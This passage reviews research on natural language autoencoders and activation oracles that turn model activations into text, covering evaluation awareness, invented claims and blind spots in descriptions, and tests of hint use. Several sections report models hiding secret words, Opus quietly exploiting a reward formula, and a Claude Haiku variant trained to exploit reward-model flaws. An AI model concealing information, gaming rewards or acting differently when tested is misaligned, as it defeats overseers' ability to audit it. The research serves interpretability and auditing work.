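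To measure awareness of being tested, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as aware if a language model grader found awareness in any of the descriptions. The grader agreed with human ratings on 97% of 186 descriptions. Of 50 ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, no response mentioned being tested. The blackmail evaluation was the only one where more than 5% of responses mentioned being tested. There, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the text did, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

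The measure also changed as expected when the researchers altered the prompts or the activations. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although some differences were within noise. On six evaluations, the measure rose when they steered the activations towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered away from it.

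In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that none of this shows the model believed it was being tested. The activations might represent only artificial wording or a benchmark's format. The steering results are harder to explain this way because the prompts stayed the same. But the steering vector came from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so it may have introduced the topic of testing without making the model believe it was being tested. The evidence supports a claim about differences between conditions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as the model's degree of confidence.

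### Invented content

The descriptions also contain false statements about the text the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found these at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat throughout training even as reconstruction improved. For example, when the model read a passage on Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The team therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and checks the conclusions with other methods.

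*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a benchmark on open models by Blank and colleagues in which nearly every description contained a claim that the context contradicted. A reader can check such claims against the text. Claims about what the model intends are harder to check, and there is no reason to assume that they are more accurate.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

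Šekrst and Geld argue that a description must identify an activation for the reconstructor to rebuild it, but need not explain what the activation does. A library's shelf number similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. The reconstructor could therefore rebuild an activation from a false description.

Denamganaï gives a proof of a related point. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "Jupiter" and "Saturn" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. If σ is the swap, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, then

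(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

Every rebuilt activation is the same as before, so the FVE is unchanged, but a person reading the descriptions would be wrong about both planets. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings.

The initial training on English summaries makes such a private code less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the descriptions' ordinary meaning. This rules out a large hidden code, but the descriptions can still contain false claims. In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, an autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version. A language model judged only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible,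 and only 7.6% of the standard version's.

Šekrst and Geld say the better test is to change the internal state and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Anthropic had run this kind of test in 2025, using a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing an internal feature for Texas with one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests by editing descriptions. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the activation at one token of the formula and changed "rewarded" to "penalised". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. Opus then gave odd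 numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead.

This is the study's best evidence that a description can capture something that affects an answer under reward pressure. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, that the added vector simply carries the edit's content and works much like a new instruction. The behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

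### Where the knowledge comes from

A describing model is a language model with its own knowledge. If an activation reveals that the prompt mentioned Japan, the describing model can add that the currency is the yen, even if the model that produced the activation hadn't represented this. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested for this problem. Privileged information here means information available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

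The study compared two earlier methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), with a copy of the same model that received only the original text and the question. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the model with no further training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about the activations at every token. The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays.

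| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Access to activations gave no overall advantage. The team then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations, and had another copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. This second copy got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for LIT, but did worse than LIT on athletes' sports (76% against 84%). A describing model could therefore succeed on many of these questions by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. The team also gave the describing model and the model it described different knowledge, and the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge.

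This shows that the earlier benchmarks were poor evidence that a method reads a model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that activations never add information. The secret-word test by Karvonen and colleagues is good evidence that they sometimes do, because the word was absent from the prompt and the oracle came from the original model, which had never learned the secret.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide a second reply in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They combined activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had an autoencoder describe the result. In four models, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word, such as "queen". The rate was 77 to 82% in cases where the third word alone never produced that word. No prompt corresponded to the combined vector, so the descriptions must have depended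 on the vector itself. They also subtracted the original model's activations from those of models that concealed a secret word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of these models.

In an Anthropic study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the models that score replies. An auditing agent using the descriptions could discover this motive without seeing the training data. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the same fine-tuned model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of those flaws. This makes the result weaker evidence that the knowledge was active when the model gave a particular answer, though that may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned.

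### Blind spots

An oracle can also perform worse when it is trained on the model it will examine. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They trained oracles on the activations of these copies and of the original model. The table gives recovery rates for models that offered clues and had been trained only on the word game.

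| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model concealing a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model concealing the same word | 35% | 51% |

Surprisingly, the oracle trained on the matching model did worst. Probes could still decode the word from that oracle's activations, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. The oracles differed less on models trained to refuse questions about the word, which were harder for all of them. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the examined model does not represent it.

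### The test on hint use

In October 2026, Denamganaï tested whether written descriptions of activations reveal that a hint caused an answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. The four kinds of hint, which Young also used, included a professor's opinion and an answer in metadata. As in the paired-prompt test, a run without the hint showed whether each response was motivated or aligned.

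Each reader had to choose between two accounts, one stating that the hint drove the answer and the other that the answer was the model's own. Some readers saw a description of the activation just before the answer letter. Others saw the transcript up to the same point. As a control, every reader also judged the same pairs using a description or transcript from another case. The score is the share of the possible improvement over this control:

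gain = (AUC − control AUC) / (1 − control AUC)

If the control AUC is 0.6 and the real one is 0.7, the gain is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

The hint's correctness was again a possible shortcut. On one question set, predicting that the hint caused the answer whenever the hint was wrong gave an AUC of 0.82. The fairest results therefore come from cases where every hint was wrong.

In those cases, a language model gained 17% from reading Qwen's transcript and nothing from reading the descriptions. For Gemma, it gained only 4% from the transcript. No method of reading the descriptions gained more than 8% on either model, so they were less useful than the transcript for Qwen and had no clear advantage for Gemma. The transcript reader may have succeeded on Qwen just by guessing which hints a model would follow.

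The activations did contain relevant information, since trained probes separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and that an answer was due. The training objective may explain the omission. If the hint's role accounts for only a small part of the variation in activations, the verbalizer loses almost no reward by leaving it out.

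The test covered one token position, where the probe had worked best on Qwen, and descriptions at other positions might mention the hint. Anthropic's reward experiment also depended on choosing a token where the model strongly represented the reward. Denamganaï also tried an activation oracle on Gemma, which did no better. However, its only instruction was "Describe this text." An oracle asked directly about the hint might do better, although the question could also lead it to guess.

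### Controls for a claim about causes

Suppose a model changes its answer from Jupiter to Saturn after a professor's hint, and a describing model interprets its activations as deference to the professor. Researchers could test whether the activations contributed to that description by giving the describing model only the prompt, as Li and colleagues did. If it produces the same description, it may have inferred the deference from the hint in the prompt. Researchers could also give it activations from a different conversation to measure how often it produces that description regardless of its input.

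The description should also distinguish this case from one where the transcript has the same hint and answer but the model would have chosen Saturn without the hint. Denamganaï proposes a stricter version, in which researchers steer the model's activations in two different ways while keeping the transcript identical. Someone reading only the transcript could then only guess which way the model was steered, so doing better than chance would require information from the activations. Because researchers know the influence in advance in such tests, they can also measure how often the descriptions miss it.

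Passing these tests would show that a description reveals the hint's influence, but the model might not use the information it contains. Researchers would also need to remove the claim about the professor, rebuild the activation from the edited description and apply the difference to the model. If the description has identified the cause, the model should return to Jupiter when the hint changed its answer, but stay with Saturn when it would have chosen Saturn anyway. Removing an unrelated claim, or adding a random vector of the same size, should have much less effect. Comparing these two cases would also address the objection by Šekrst and Geld, since an edit that worked like a new instruction would probably change the answer in both.
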